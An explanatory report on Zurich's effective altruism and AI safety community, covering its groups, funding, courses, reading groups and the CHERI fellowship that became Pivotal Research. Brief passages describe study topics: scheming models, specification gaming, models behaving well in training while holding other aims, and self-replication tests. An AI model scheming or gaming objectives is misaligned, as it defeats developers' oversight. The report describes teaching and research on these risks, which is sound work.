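# The AI safety and effective altruism community in Zurich

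## The Zurich groups, their history and who pays for them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on them. In *Effective altruism*, Caviola frames it as the question of how to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Members answer this question differently and work on a range of broad problems, which they call cause areas, such as global health, animal welfare, pandemics and artificial intelligence.

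AI safety, one of those cause areas, is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, through technical research and governance. AI alignment is the part concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Many effective altruists prioritise AI because they regard it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Funders often prefer the wider term global catastrophic risk, which covers any risk of severe worldwide harm, such as an engineered pandemic. A person can work on AI safety without any interest in effective altruism, and the Zurich organisers have had to decide how closely to link the two.

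Three groups do most of the organising. EA Zurich, the general local group, has no staff and tells prospective helpers that its talks, reading groups and socials are run by interested members. The University of Zurich's *Student Organizations* page lists it. Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) covers only AI and offers talks, a course and a paper reading group. It reported a team of seven volunteers in early 2026. EA Switzerland (EACH), the national association, counts around 200 active members, two full-time organisers and local groups in Basel, Bern, Geneva, Lausanne and Zurich. The groups' work overlaps. For example, EA Switzerland provides the individual career support that ZAIS lists among its own activities, and the two applied together for money to pay a ZAIS director.

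### From two associations to one

Organised effective altruism in Switzerland predates all of these groups. An earlier association in Basel, also called Effective Altruism Switzerland and also abbreviated EACH, dissolved on 15 December 2015, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *ANBI Information*. It was one of the foundation's two predecessors. The foundation later incubated projects such as Raising for Effective Giving, which raised more than $14 million for charities from poker players, according to its co-founder Caviola, and Sentience Politics, which launched a national initiative to ban factory farming.

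Today's EA Switzerland has a different origin. The association's published strategy, *EA Switzerland* (Pham and marcel.steimke, 2024), dates the founding of EA Geneva to 13 October 2015 and the start of EA Zurich to 2016. EA Geneva shared some history with the foundation but soon developed separately. The two registered associations later merged to form EA Switzerland. The strategy gives no date for the merger, but the new name was in use by June 2023, when a large American funder awarded EA Switzerland a grant. The merged body legally exists within the Geneva association, which was still listed as active in June 2026 on Onlineinfo.ch's company-data page, *Association Effective Altruism Geneva*. EA Switzerland also first hosted CHERI, a summer research fellowship that moved to London in 2024 and became Pivotal Research.

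Zurich AI Safety began as a reading group called Zurich AI Alignment (ZAIA). Since 2022 it has also organised speaker events, social gatherings and courses, so the reading group must date from 2022 or earlier. The group's 2025 call for directors, its 2026 job advertisement and a profile under its old name do not give a founder or founding date. The profile describes the members as students, researchers and professionals who teach an introductory course each semester, discuss recent papers and collaborate on research projects.

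The group also did not explain its change of name in either notice. It had made the change by the time of the 2025 call, which ZAIS published before its first large conference, the Zurich AI Safety Day of 27 September 2025. "Safety" is the broader word and suits a group that by then wanted to connect people in governance as well as technical research. More than 200 people attended the conference. In July 2026, Santos, mariuswenk and patrickwidmann announced in *Save the date* (2026) a two-day successor on 7 and 8 November at ETH Zurich, the city's federal technical university. They hoped more than 300 people would attend.

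### Principles first, or AI first

Pham and marcel.steimke, then EA Switzerland's only staff, built the 2024 strategy around a choice that any group of this kind faces about how to promote itself. Such a group can invite people to think about how to do the most good and let them choose which problem to work on, or it can advertise a specific problem, such as AI, and introduce the wider philosophy later, if at all.

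In the first route, which they call "Question-First", people come because the principles of effective altruism appeal to them, and look for a cause afterwards. This route attracts generalists and produces a community that is more of a social circle, open to anyone. Pham and marcel.steimke think people who already hold the principles may find it easier to change career. But people who arrive this way can be slow to settle on anything, and so never try anything out. The principles are also abstract, and some newcomers lose interest before they find a concrete way to act on them.

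On the "Answer-First" route, people come for AI, biosecurity or alternative proteins and discover effective altruism through the events they attend. This attracts specialists and makes the community more exclusive and more like a professional network. Concrete topics are easier to promote than philosophy, and organisers can recruit where interested people already gather. But Pham and marcel.steimke list more drawbacks for this route. Newcomers may drift away from the principles or never adopt them. People who identify strongly with one topic may find it harder to admit mistakes about it, and a group of them can slide into groupthink. Some will choose the right field but work on an unimportant problem within it, because they were never interested in comparing problems. A community of specialists may also lack all-rounders who are happy to support a good project on any subject. Pham and marcel.steimke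 think a large enough community with both kinds of people would solve that last problem. These are all their judgements, and they give no figures on how many people each route keeps or loses.

They responded by building two tracks and letting people move between them. On the EA-Principles track, a student might hear a talk at a Swiss university, subscribe to the newsletter, join an introductory fellowship or a retreat, help organise a group, and then apply for a grant or a job. On a Cause-Specific track, a student might attend a round table on AI, follow the AI group's calendar, take part in a research hackathon, do the Pivotal fellowship, and then apply for funding to do independent research. People who start with the principles can switch tracks after choosing a cause, while those who start with AI should ideally spend some time on the principles.

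EA Switzerland planned to give 60% of its community-building effort, excluding administration, to the principles track and 40% to causes. Pham and marcel.steimke expected roughly equal effort on careers in both tracks, because the 60% also had to cover work on donations and reflection on effective altruism itself, while most of the 40% would go to helping people into careers. They described the split as a medium-term arrangement and wrote that they would ideally do more principles work.

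They meant to review the document every year, but version 1.1, from July 2024, appears to be the latest the association has published. Developments since then have leaned towards AI. *Learnings from the Zurich AI Safety Day* explains that the organisers decided an AI safety label would attract people already working with AI better than an effective altruism label would. Effective Altruism Switzerland reported in 2026 that most of the career changes its support programme helped bring about were in AI safety. This alone does not prove that the association abandoned its 60/40 plan, because people who come for the principles may well choose AI after thinking it over, as Pham and marcel.steimke expected many to do. Whether that outcome is reassuring depends partly on who provides the funding.

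### The money and its influence

The two most important funds for effective altruism groups are the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) and the Community Building Grants programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an international support organisation. Pham and marcel.steimke thank their "peers" in the grants programme, which suggests that EA Switzerland belongs to it. They say 80 to 90% of the money in both funds came from the global catastrophic risk team at Open Philanthropy, the American funder now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's separate team for global health and wellbeing funded little general community building.

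Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk programme recommended a grant of $4,929,000 for the EAIF to pass on to people and organisations that would grow or improve the effective altruism community. By comparison, the EAIF gave out $1.4 million in all of 2024, according to Besceli's *Marginal funding at EAIF*. So a group that taught only the general principles of effective altruism could easily have been funded with money meant to reduce catastrophic risk.

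Pham and marcel.steimke noted that Open Philanthropy valued moving one person into work on existential risk far more highly than moving one into causes with nearer-term benefits. If EA Switzerland disagreed and taught principles instead of promoting particular causes, many of its new members would probably still end up in the causes the funder preferred, because the same reasoning had already led so many others there. The association could then claim to be neutral while delivering what its funder wanted, and Pham and marcel.steimke openly asked whether that was legitimate.

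They argued that a funder's priorities are some evidence about what matters, but not a reason to defer automatically. They also "want to believe" that people who come for the principles will think for themselves. Those people may well settle on AI or biosecurity, but a programme that starts from principles leaves more room for someone to choose another path and prove the organisers wrong than one that features only favoured causes. For that reason they declined to give up cause neutrality, the practice of not deciding in advance which problem deserves the effort.

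This answer is honest, but it relies on hope. Testing it would require knowing how many people come in through the principles and then choose something the funder does not favour, and in 2024 EA Switzerland was still building its system for measuring results. The record of career changes, mostly in AI safety, is what one would expect whether members had reasoned their way to AI or money and programmes had steered them there.

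The two organisers considered other arguments on both sides. They doubted that effective altruism was still a good name for addressing the wider public after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. Citing Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, they accepted that existential risk had gained attention in society at large, so introducing people to effective altruism first was probably not the most effective way to recruit them to work on it. But they also cited the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, who feared that AI might "eat" effective altruism.

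*Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy employees had stepped down from the leadership of the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) so that it could draw on a wider range of donors, and that the fund was tentatively shifting towards work on principles and away from particular causes. Its 2024 grants were consistent with that shift, with $375,700 going to effective altruism groups and $86,574 to community building for a specific cause or career path. By late 2025 the fund had granted $2.4 million for the year, and Besceli (2025) wanted to raise another $1.9 million to keep up the pace in 2026. The EAIF's parent has since merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism, so the two main sources of money for groups like EA Switzerland are now part of the same organisation.

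The money that can be traced directly to Zurich is more clearly for AI work. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Switzerland — Zurich Coworking Space* reports that EA Switzerland received CHF 90,756 (about $101,000) in June 2023 for shared offices in the city. Open Philanthropy, which recommended the grant, intended the space for people working on AI safety and other catastrophic risks. It also supported the Zurich AI Safety Day in 2025. The organisers had their funding confirmed only a month beforehand, and managed partly because a recognised student organisation could reserve rooms at ETH early and mostly for free. Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) has since secured funding for a full-time director for 14 months. It has not named the source, though the last step in choosing the director was an hour's call with what it calls its main funder. Effective altruism itself is still eligible for support,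 as an open call from Coefficient Giving lists it alongside catastrophic risk and forecasting. CSDE, a University of Washington research centre, reposted the call in *Coefficient Giving* (2026).

### A rich city that people do not leave

The group depends heavily on foreign donors, although Switzerland is one of the world's wealthiest countries. Average disposable income there was CHF 6,706 a month in 2021. Pham and marcel.steimke saw this wealth as an opportunity, because professionals with savings can afford to start a project or leave a job. The organisers suspected, however, that a culture that prizes security keeps many from taking such risks. Engineers and bankers are also a natural audience for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. EA Switzerland still prefers to help people change careers, which it thinks can do more good than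 a donation pledge, but it has considered asking high earners to fund local projects. This would reduce its dependence on one American donor.

The same wealth also raises costs. A Swiss resident working remotely for a charity abroad needs a higher salary than a colleague elsewhere, and a project costs more to run in Zurich than in most other places. Employers such as Google, Meta and IBM can outbid almost any non-profit for an ETH engineer. AI safety groups compete with these companies for staff, but also recruit from them. ZAIS attributes the city's large pool of talent to ETH, the University of Zurich and the technology firms, and in its 2025 call it added Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, to the list.

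Pham and marcel.steimke estimated that over 80% of their community was international, compared with nearly 30% of the Swiss population who were born abroad as of 2015. They thought this made members more open-minded, and it lets the groups work in English. But both ZAIS and EA Switzerland told applicants for paid posts in 2026 that they could consider only citizens of Switzerland, the EU or the other EFTA countries, and people who already held a Swiss work permit.

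People tend to stay once they have settled. In the 2022 EA Survey, a worldwide poll of the movement's members, almost twice as many respondents lived in Switzerland as had been born there. A stable membership should help a community that otherwise loses its students every few years. The two organisers wanted to recruit long-term residents who could mentor others and maintain institutional memory, but they left most of this recruiting to the local groups. The effective altruists who take the most consequential jobs generally move abroad for them. Those who remain in Zurich need something worthwhile to do there, and in 2024 Pham and marcel.steimke thought that Switzerland had too few such projects and that capable people therefore stayed in comfortable jobs that did less good.

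## Introducing newcomers and teaching AI safety

A newcomer in Zurich can have lunch with EA Zurich one week and discuss a technical paper with ZAIS the next. Newcomers can do these activities in any order, but the activities require very different amounts of time and knowledge, and someone who starts with the wrong one may well be bored or lost.

### Lunches, discussions and meetups

Lunch is the easiest place for newcomers to start. EA Zurich's members meet every two weeks at a vegan university canteen. They used to meet monthly at ETH's Polyterrasse canteen, where EA Zurich's *Lunch & Learn* listed ten attendees. Newcomers don't have to read anything beforehand, and students already on campus lose no time by going. The lunches suit professionals less well, and a visitor's impression depends heavily on who is at the table.

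People with jobs may prefer EA Zurich's *EAZ Open Meetup*, an evening event scheduled for around the 20th of each month in 2026. It is held at PEAKS, a shared office in the city centre where EA Switzerland has its desks. The hosts suggest a few topics, visitors can bring their own, and small talk is welcome. The informal format makes it easy to join, but someone who wants to learn what effective altruism is could leave without a clear explanation.

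Newcomers can start with introductory talks and discussion groups. A talk at ETH called "Your Path to Impact" covered careers, donations and the community. For EA Zurich's discussion group *Who matters?*, participants read three short texts, on the drowning child thought experiment, radical empathy and the importance of future generations. They then met in an ETH library to debate whether distant people, future people and animals matter as much as people in Switzerland. The invitation claimed that charities in these areas are often 100 times more effective than usual, but gave no calculation. It also encouraged participants to read the comments under the articles, where they could find disagreement.

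All these events can go well on the evening and lead to nothing. *Regional EA groups should incubate more* (2026), by an EA Switzerland organiser, describes energetic conversations with newcomers who never came back or followed up on any suggestion. The organiser thinks groups should look for people who already care about doing good effectively and stop trying to convert the rest, because a few evenings will not change an adult's character. The evidence is anecdotes about talented friends of effective altruists who hear about the ideas for years and still do not act on them. The argument applies better to the principles-based events than to teaching about AI, because a machine-learning student may already care about the consequences of the technology and not know that anyone works on them.

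The same organiser distrusts turnout as a measure of success: "Twenty people at a free event with catering tell me very little." The organiser considers it a better sign when the same people come to a third event without a reminder. Neither EA Zurich nor ZAIS appears to publish how many people return.

### AI Futures

ZAIS's main offering for beginners is AI Futures, a series of evening sessions that combine explanations with group discussion and exercises. It is open to students, professionals and anyone else curious about AI, and requires no technical background.

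The content has changed between series. *AI Futures* set out the first in six parts. It began with today's technology and the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, then covered forecasting, the alignment problem, governance, possible long-term futures and personal planning. The 2026 programme in *AI Futures* has five parts, with a new session on the economy after AGI and a single evening on alignment and governance called "What's the Plan?". Participants therefore hear more about what AI might do to society and less about why it is hard to make a system reliably pursue the right aims. This probably widens the audience, but it leaves more for the course to teach.

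ZAIS reported in its 2025 call for directors that the series had attracted up to 40 new participants per session. An undated session on forecasting in *AI Futures* had 45 people listed as going, and the 2026 "What's the Plan?" session had 27. Both counts predate the events and are not final. The closing session of the 2026 series had a waiting list. The series clearly attracts interest, but a newcomer can attend and enjoy all five evenings without ever being asked to do anything between sessions.

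Between talks, ZAIS holds open meetups at PEAKS. Its *AI Futures Unplugged* has no agenda, presentation or required reading, and conversation ranges from technical alignment to economics. An earlier summer edition, run by ZAIA, met outdoors near a playground and listed 57 attendees. The meetups are useful for people who still have a question after a talk or know nobody else who shares their worry. The organiser at EA Switzerland considers a first like-minded contact the most valuable one a group can provide, because few people start working on an unusual problem alone.

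The programme also follows the academic calendar. In summer 2026 ZAIS ran only monthly meetups while many of its organisers were busy with exams and holidays, and planned to resume its normal programme in September. Someone who became interested in July would have had little to join until then. ZAIS wanted a paid director partly for continuity. The duties listed in its 2026 job advertisement include making sure volunteers follow through on events and documentation, and stepping in when they do not.

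### The AI Safety Fundamentals course

Newcomers who have heard about AI safety can start studying it in ZAIS's course, which has run under slightly different names. *AI Safety Intro Evening*, an undated page for a 90-minute event in ETH's main building, gives the only length on record, six weeks. At the event, students introduced the field to an audience listed at 53 and explained what their "AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme" included. The current course may be longer or shorter. No syllabus, cohort size or completion rate for Zurich seems to be publicly available, so anyone deciding whether to join or fund the course lacks important information.

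The international course with the same name gives some idea of what to expect. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* describes eight weeks of reading and a final project. Groups of four to six people with similar prior knowledge met a facilitator for 90 minutes a week. Roughly the first half of the course covered the reasons for worrying about AGI, and the second half covered proposed technical solutions.

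A group at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, has published a more recent outline. Its four-session *AI Safety Fellowship* in spring 2026 started with why alignment differs from ordinary debugging. Participants then studied specification gaming, in which a system meets its objective as written but not as intended, and the limits of training models on human feedback. The third session covered models that might behave well in training while having other aims, and the last covered supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Participants needed to know basic machine learning but nothing about AI safety.

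The Lausanne organisers also removed homework, a common reason for quitting. Participants spent the first 40 minutes of each 90-minute session reading and the rest discussing the text, and they got a free dinner. The organisers asked people not to sign up unless they could attend at least three of the four sessions. They listed 16 attendees but no completion figures, so we can't tell how well this worked. A drawback is that the four sessions allowed less than three hours of reading in total.

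Figures on who finishes are available from Germany. AIS Collab Germany, a volunteer programme with mostly online discussion groups, published results for two cohorts:

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 118 | 83 |
| Attended at least once | 63 | 60 |
| Completed | 30 | 38 |
| Projects submitted | Fewer than 5 | 2 |
| Preparation per week | About 135 minutes | About 145 minutes |

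The winter cohort's largest loss was the 55 applicants who never turned up. Weekly attendance then fell from about 90% to about 40% by week eight. In the summer cohort, it started at about 78%, dropped to 38% around weeks six and seven, and recovered to 48% at the end. AI Safety Collab, a shared course that local groups in Europe and elsewhere can adopt, reports a similar 54% completion rate for recent cohorts. Its winter 2026 edition had an orientation week and four weeks of discussion in groups of five to ten. Zurich does not appear to have taken part, though AI Safety Collab handles applications and scheduling centrally, which would suit a team of seven volunteers.

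The German organisers wanted to make exercises and final projects compulsory, screen applicants better and collect people's availability before forming groups. Compulsory work and better screening would deter some casual participants, which may be the intention. Moderators and organisers worked roughly nine to ten hours for each person who completed the course. At that rate, ten graduates in Zurich would take 90 to 100 volunteer hours, a heavy load for people who also have exams.

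### The paper reading group

The reading group is ZAIS's oldest and most demanding activity. It discusses recent research, mainly technical, and one listing for Zurich AI Safety's *Paper Reading Group* shows a free one-hour session. ZAIS recommends some experience with machine learning and some background in AI safety. Someone who has finished the Zurich course or a similar one should be ready, and others can check whether they recognise the topics in an AI alignment syllabus. The 2026 calendar largely alternated reading groups with AI Futures talks, so a beginner who went to whichever event was next could easily end up in a session that was too advanced for them.

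Three sessions show the range:

- Zurich AI Safety's *Paper Reading Group* on subliminal learning had 12 people listed as attending. The paper asks whether language models can pass on behavioural traits through training data whose content has nothing to do with those traits. The group also discussed ongoing research by Isaia Gisler on the same phenomenon in natural language.
- A *Paper Reading Group* on Anthropic's risk report for its model Claude Mythos Preview listed 16. The report asks how much danger could come from the model acting against its developers' intentions, and how well Anthropic can manage it. The model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations so that they could fix such flaws.
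- Zurich AI Safety's *Paper Reading Group* on anti-scheming research from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation with desks at PEAKS, listed 23. The paper asks whether training can stop a model from secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Alex Lloyd, one of its co-authors, presented it.

These counts come from event pages and may include people who registered but did not attend. The session with a co-author had the highest count, as one would expect, but three sessions are too few to establish a pattern. That session also gave participants the chance to question someone who did the work, which online courses rarely offer.

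A group like this has to balance openness against the quality of its discussions. The EA Switzerland organiser compares a mixed discussion group to beach volleyball, where the weakest player sets the level and the strongest lose interest. ZAIS handles this with recommendations instead of an entrance test. It also helps people who come unprepared. The Mythos session opened with a summary, and reading the anti-scheming paper beforehand was optional. This lets more people take part, but a discussion in which half the participants have read only a summary will not cover the methods in much depth.

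An *ML Bootcamp study group* in Zurich was for people who preferred writing code to discussing papers. It worked through material from ARENA, a selective training programme for AI safety engineers, with exercises ranging from deep learning basics to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Participants needed to know mathematics and Python. They met for three hours every second Saturday and worked mostly on their own, but could ask each other for help. The group's page listed seven sign-ups.

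### A weekend away, and hackathons elsewhere

ZAIS scheduled its first community retreat for 24 to 26 July 2026 at the youth hostel in Richterswil, on Lake Zurich. Organising a first retreat was among the new director's tasks. No account of the weekend is readily available, so whether it took place is unconfirmed. A retreat takes a whole weekend and suits people who already know they are interested. It probably helps participants get to know each other better, but the EA Switzerland organiser warns that a person needs perhaps three to six others to exchange ideas with, and that groups waste effort trying to make everyone friends with everyone.

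At a hackathon, small teams spend a weekend building a project and then submit it. EA Switzerland had Alignment Jams, a series of AI safety hackathons, in mind for its cause-specific track. Searches turn up no AI safety hackathon in Zurich, though a small one may have taken place without a public page. The city does host general AI events such as the 36-hour *Zurich Hackathon*, with challenges in banking, government, healthcare and industry.

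The documented safety hackathons were in Lausanne. In 2024 EPFL hosted the *METR x Apart LLM Testing Hackathon Hub @EPFL*, a local site for an event by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Apart Research, which organises research hackathons. Over 54 hours, participants designed tasks to measure whether a language model could replicate itself. The organisers welcomed all skill levels and offered bounties of more than $4,000 and possible co-authorship with METR. EPFL was also a hub for the *AI Safety Forecasting Hackathon* from 31 October to 2 November 2025, where teams could submit forecasting models, benchmarks or policy briefs. Students from Zurich can find out whether they enjoy research by taking the train to a weekend event like these.

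### One student's semester

This example follows a hypothetical ETH master's student who has trained neural networks but never read anything about AI safety. The timetable is also invented, but where records exist, the hours come from them.

| Period | Activity | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late September | An AI Futures session | About 1.5 hours, once | Assumed length |
| October to mid-November | AI Safety Fundamentals | Just under 4 hours a week | Six weeks from an older Zurich page, 90-minute meetings from the international course, reading time from Germany |
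| Late November and December | Three paper reading groups | About 3 hours each | One-hour session on record, two hours of reading assumed |

This comes to about 34 hours over the semester, most of it in the course. She could skip the EA Zurich events, or go to a lunch to find out why so many people in the group talk about cause areas. If ZAIS had no course that autumn, she could take BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* instead, which would take about 30 hours. She knows enough machine learning for the reading group, but she should not replace the course with it, because she would miss the arguments that the papers rely on without explaining.

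A newcomer may first drop out after the talk, when nobody has asked her to do anything and the course requires an application. There is no published figure for how many people in Zurich drop out at this step. She may also drop out between applying and the first meeting. If 20 people applied in Zurich and dropped out at the same rates as the German cohorts, between 11 and 14 would attend at least once and between five and nine would finish. These numbers are only an illustration, and a course that meets in person at the students' own university might keep more of them.

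Participants are most likely to drop out in the middle weeks of the course, when the novelty has gone and coursework deadlines arrive. The reported reading time may be an underestimate. Only 18 of 63 German participants answered the survey in winter and eight of 60 in summer, and people who had quit because the reading took too long were probably the least likely to reply. A participant who finishes still has to find something to do with what she has learned, and very few of the German participants submitted a project.

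## The summer research fellowship that began as CHERI and moved to London

A research fellowship is one way for a student who has finished an introductory course to find out whether she can do research. Junior researchers spend several weeks working on a project with a mentor. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) began running one in 2021. It is now the Pivotal Research Fellowship in London and accepts about 3% of applicants.

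### From application to finished project

The fellowship has been a nine-week, full-time program since it moved to London. For the summer 2026 cohort, Pivotal Research asked applicants to fill in a general form, which it expected to take most people under an hour, and a 15 to 30 minute section for each mentor they wanted to work with. Shortlisted candidates then did a short video interview, a mentor-specific work task, and a personal interview.

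Since 2025, applicants have chosen mentors at the start. Before that, Pivotal picked fellows first and matched them with mentors afterwards. According to Pivotal Research's *Applications open*, the reason was that experienced researchers who have already thought about which questions matter can give a project a clear scope from the start. The change probably suits applicants without a fixed idea better than those who arrive with one.

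Each fellow talks to their mentor every week. The mentors work at other organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026, *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*). A research manager from Pivotal also meets each fellow weekly to help them narrow their question, get past obstacles and plan their career. Fellows work at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office they share with other AI safety researchers.

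Fellows usually produce a paper or a policy brief, which they own. Strong projects can continue for up to six months with funding, mentorship and a desk. Co-director Tobias Häberli, writing as tobias h, said about 70% of recent fellows had continued. He put the pay for the nine weeks at £6,000 to £8,000, plus £2,000 for accommodation and help with travel.

### The Swiss years

Naomi Nederlof of EA Geneva founded CHERI as a project of EA Switzerland. Its original aim, according to EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)*, was to get students, researchers and professors to do useful work on global catastrophic risks. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists the first known grant, $34,064 for Nederlof to run a six-week summer programme for up to 10 students.

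Ozzie Gooen, the guest fund manager who wrote up the grant, considered it safe in some ways because EA Geneva had run in-person events without notable problems and ten students seemed manageable. Gooen also saw risks, since nobody had run this programme before, the planning was at an early stage, and Nederlof still had to find more advisers, mainly mentors. Gooen was even less certain about the students, because Stanford and other centres ran similar programmes that accepted applicants from anywhere, and a promising student at a Swiss university might go to one of those instead.

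Gooen supported the grant partly because an earlier programme at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had been good but too small, and was not running in 2021. Gooen did not expect the students' projects to be of much direct use, but hoped they would point to better work later.

CHERI at first invited students at Swiss universities and Swiss students abroad. It then seems to have accepted applicants from elsewhere in Europe, and Gooen had the impression that worldwide demand that summer was higher than expected. So there were enough applicants, but we can't tell whether there would have been enough from Switzerland alone. EA Forum's *Pivotal Research* lists several write-ups from August and September 2021 on how economists could help prevent pandemics, attitudes to uncertainty about existential risk, and the ethics of aligning AGI.

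The 2022 programme ran for eight weeks and had 21 fellows. Applicants submitted either a one-page project or five possible research questions, and those who passed this stage had an interview and took a reasoning test that included a short essay. The CHERI team then matched them with mentors. The fellows met in person for the first week, from 4 to 8 July, and for the final weekend in late August. Each received CHF 6,000, after CHERI greatly raised its planned stipend to match the programmes at Stanford and Cambridge.

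There is no public record of where the 2021 fellows worked, where the 2022 fellows met, or how many in either year came from Zurich. CHERI advertised in Swiss university newsletters in 2022, so students at ETH or the University of Zurich may well have seen it. But the fellowship's known connections are with Geneva, where CHERI held the whole 2023 programme in person from 3 July to 27 August. That year it particularly wanted people interested in governance because it had close contacts with policy organisations. Applicants completed tasks taking 1 to 1.5 hours and then had a 20-minute interview.

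### What the fellows reported in 2022

In the summer of 2022, CHERI and its counterparts at Stanford (SERI) and Cambridge (CERI) gave their fellows the same three questionnaires, at the beginning, middle and end of their programmes. The programmes were similar enough to compare, but differed in how they recruited and how much time fellows spent together.

| | Stanford (SERI) | Switzerland (CHERI) | Cambridge (CERI) |
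|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Applications | About 325 | About 80 | About 650 |
| Fellows | 33 | 21 | 24 |
| Fellows as a share of applications | 10% | 26% | 4% |
| Setting | 12 in person, 21 remote | At least a week and a weekend together | Living and working together |

The idea for the survey came from a conversation with Nederlof, and staff from all three programmes helped write the questions. The survey's author had also helped design Cambridge's application process, but had not run its fellowship day to day. The survey was therefore not an outside evaluation, but using the same questions made the answers easier to compare than those from each programme's own feedback forms.

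Of the 78 fellows, 68 (87%) answered at least one questionnaire, 50 (64%) answered the last one, and 20 completed all three. Fellows identified themselves with an anonymous code, and only the last questionnaire asked which programme they belonged to. The author could link 25 of those final answers to a first questionnaire, so the before-and-after comparisons of individuals cover about a third of the fellows. If those 25 fellows were spread evenly across the programmes, about seven were from CHERI.

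The most important question for judging careers was how likely fellows thought they were to spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average across the programmes was about 80% at the start and did not measurably rise. CHERI's fellows were roughly one standard deviation less committed and changed their minds more. Four lowered their estimates significantly, while another raised theirs more than anyone else in the survey.

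On most other questions, CHERI's results were similar to the other programmes' or slightly worse. Fellows in all three programmes typically rated their enjoyment 8 to 9 out of 10, though Cambridge scored about a point higher than the other two. CHERI fellows rated their mentors slightly lower on average for usefulness and friendliness, but the ratings varied a lot. Three CHERI fellows said they had lost between 30 and 100 hours to organisational problems, but they still seemed to enjoy the programme.

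CHERI had wanted to test whether a short time together gives most of the benefit of a whole summer in the same place, and the results were encouraging. Fellows who were partly in person felt a similar sense of community to those who were fully in person. Both groups would have been comfortable asking about ten others for a career favour, compared with four for fully remote fellows, and expected to stay in touch with about five people instead of two. However, almost all of CHERI's fellows were partly in person, almost all of Cambridge's were fully in person, and only Stanford had an even mix, so it is hard to separate the effects of setting and programme.

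The answers about research skills are harder to interpret. Fellows rated their gains at about 5.7 on a scale where 5 meant the gain from an academic internship of similar length, and they named learning to do research as one of the most valuable parts of the fellowship. Yet they felt no more comfortable taking on a major research project than before. They may have learned how hard research is, or they may have overestimated their gains. The survey did not include ratings from mentors, which might have shown which explanation was right.

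The author also admitted several mistakes:

- The first questionnaire asked about career plans, but the last one did not repeat the question.
- Fellows ranked existential risks in free text, which the author then had to sort into categories.
- The lowest score for a mentor's usefulness had the label "not very useful", which was too mild and may have distorted the ratings.
- The question about hours lost to organisational problems was badly worded, so some fellows may have counted other delays.
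- The anonymous codes were not distinctive enough, and two pairs of fellows had the same code, so the author had to discard four sets of answers.

### Did CHERI change anyone's career?

The author suggested that CHERI's fellows might have been less committed because it had so few applicants to choose from. Nederlof replied that this could be part of the explanation, but that CHERI had also deliberately chosen some people who knew little about existential risk or effective altruism. Most of them had come through the university newsletters. She saw them as high-risk, high-reward choices, because an applicant who was already committed could probably have got into a similar programme elsewhere.

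Her argument is about counterfactual impact, the difference a programme made compared with what its participants would have done without it. It is a good argument for recruiting newcomers, and an organiser at the University of Chicago reported something similar that summer. About two thirds of the Chicago fellows were new to the subject, and those newcomers came to regard work on existential risk as much more important. However, the Chicago programme used a different questionnaire, and CHERI's results included four large falls in commitment as well as one large rise. A fall is not always a bad result, since a fellow may have learned in just one summer that the career does not suit them.

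In the survey, fellows most often said that, if rejected, they would have done an internship unrelated to effective altruism or existential risk, researched or studied on their own, done nothing related to their careers, or taken a job in effective altruism outside existential risk. So the programmes probably added some research on existential risk that summer.

The survey doesn't show whether CHERI fellows changed careers. Nobody surveyed the rejected applicants, the obvious comparison group, and the last questionnaire came at the end of the programme, before most fellows could have taken a new job. Fellows who began at 80% also had little room to become more committed. The results are therefore consistent with either a large effect on a few fellows or almost no effect.

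### Why the fellowship left Switzerland

In April 2024, CHERI became Pivotal Research and announced that its fourth fellowship would run in London from 1 July to 30 August. Only the fellowship moved to the UK. The old name no longer fitted because the organisation's projects were not confined to Switzerland. Nederlof became an adviser, and Häberli, who had been CHERI's programme director, took over as co-director with Tilman Räuker.

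Pivotal moved the fellowship to London mainly because few people in Switzerland worked on catastrophic risks. In London, and especially at LISA, fellows would meet many more of them. Access to mentors mattered less, because Pivotal expected most mentoring to happen online. A commenter pointed out that London already had similar programmes, while mainland Europe had few. Pivotal largely agreed, but said it had learned from working outside the established centres that a fellowship alone is a poor way to build a new centre. A fellowship lasts only a season, and most people leave afterwards.

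This seems right but incomplete. Gooen had noticed in 2021 that the researchers EA Geneva introduced to these ideas usually left for organisations elsewhere. But Switzerland lost a programme through which a student could find paid research in the country from a university newsletter, and fellows lost easy contact with Geneva's policy organisations. A Zurich student can still apply, but she has to compete with a much larger group and move to London for nine weeks. Pivotal said it was considering other projects outside the main centres.

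Funding also increased with the move. Open Philanthropy's *Pivotal Research — Summer Research Fellowship 2024* records a grant of CHF 354,860. Pivotal had 15 fellows that year, so the grant came to nearly CHF 24,000 per fellow, although it may not have been the only funding. Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Research Fellowships* (2024) lists a second grant, made in November 2024, which totaled £686,000 after an update the following May.

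### Pivotal in 2026

Pivotal went from one cohort a year to two in 2025, and added a separate biodefence fellowship in 2026.

| Programme | Place | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not on record | Up to 10 planned |
| 2022 | Partly in person, place not on record | 21 |
| 2023 | Geneva | Not published |
| 2024 | London | 15 |
| 2025, two cohorts | London | 38 places |
| February to April 2026 | London | Not published |
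| June to August 2026 | London | About 25 planned |
| August to October 2026, biodefence | London | At least 20 planned |

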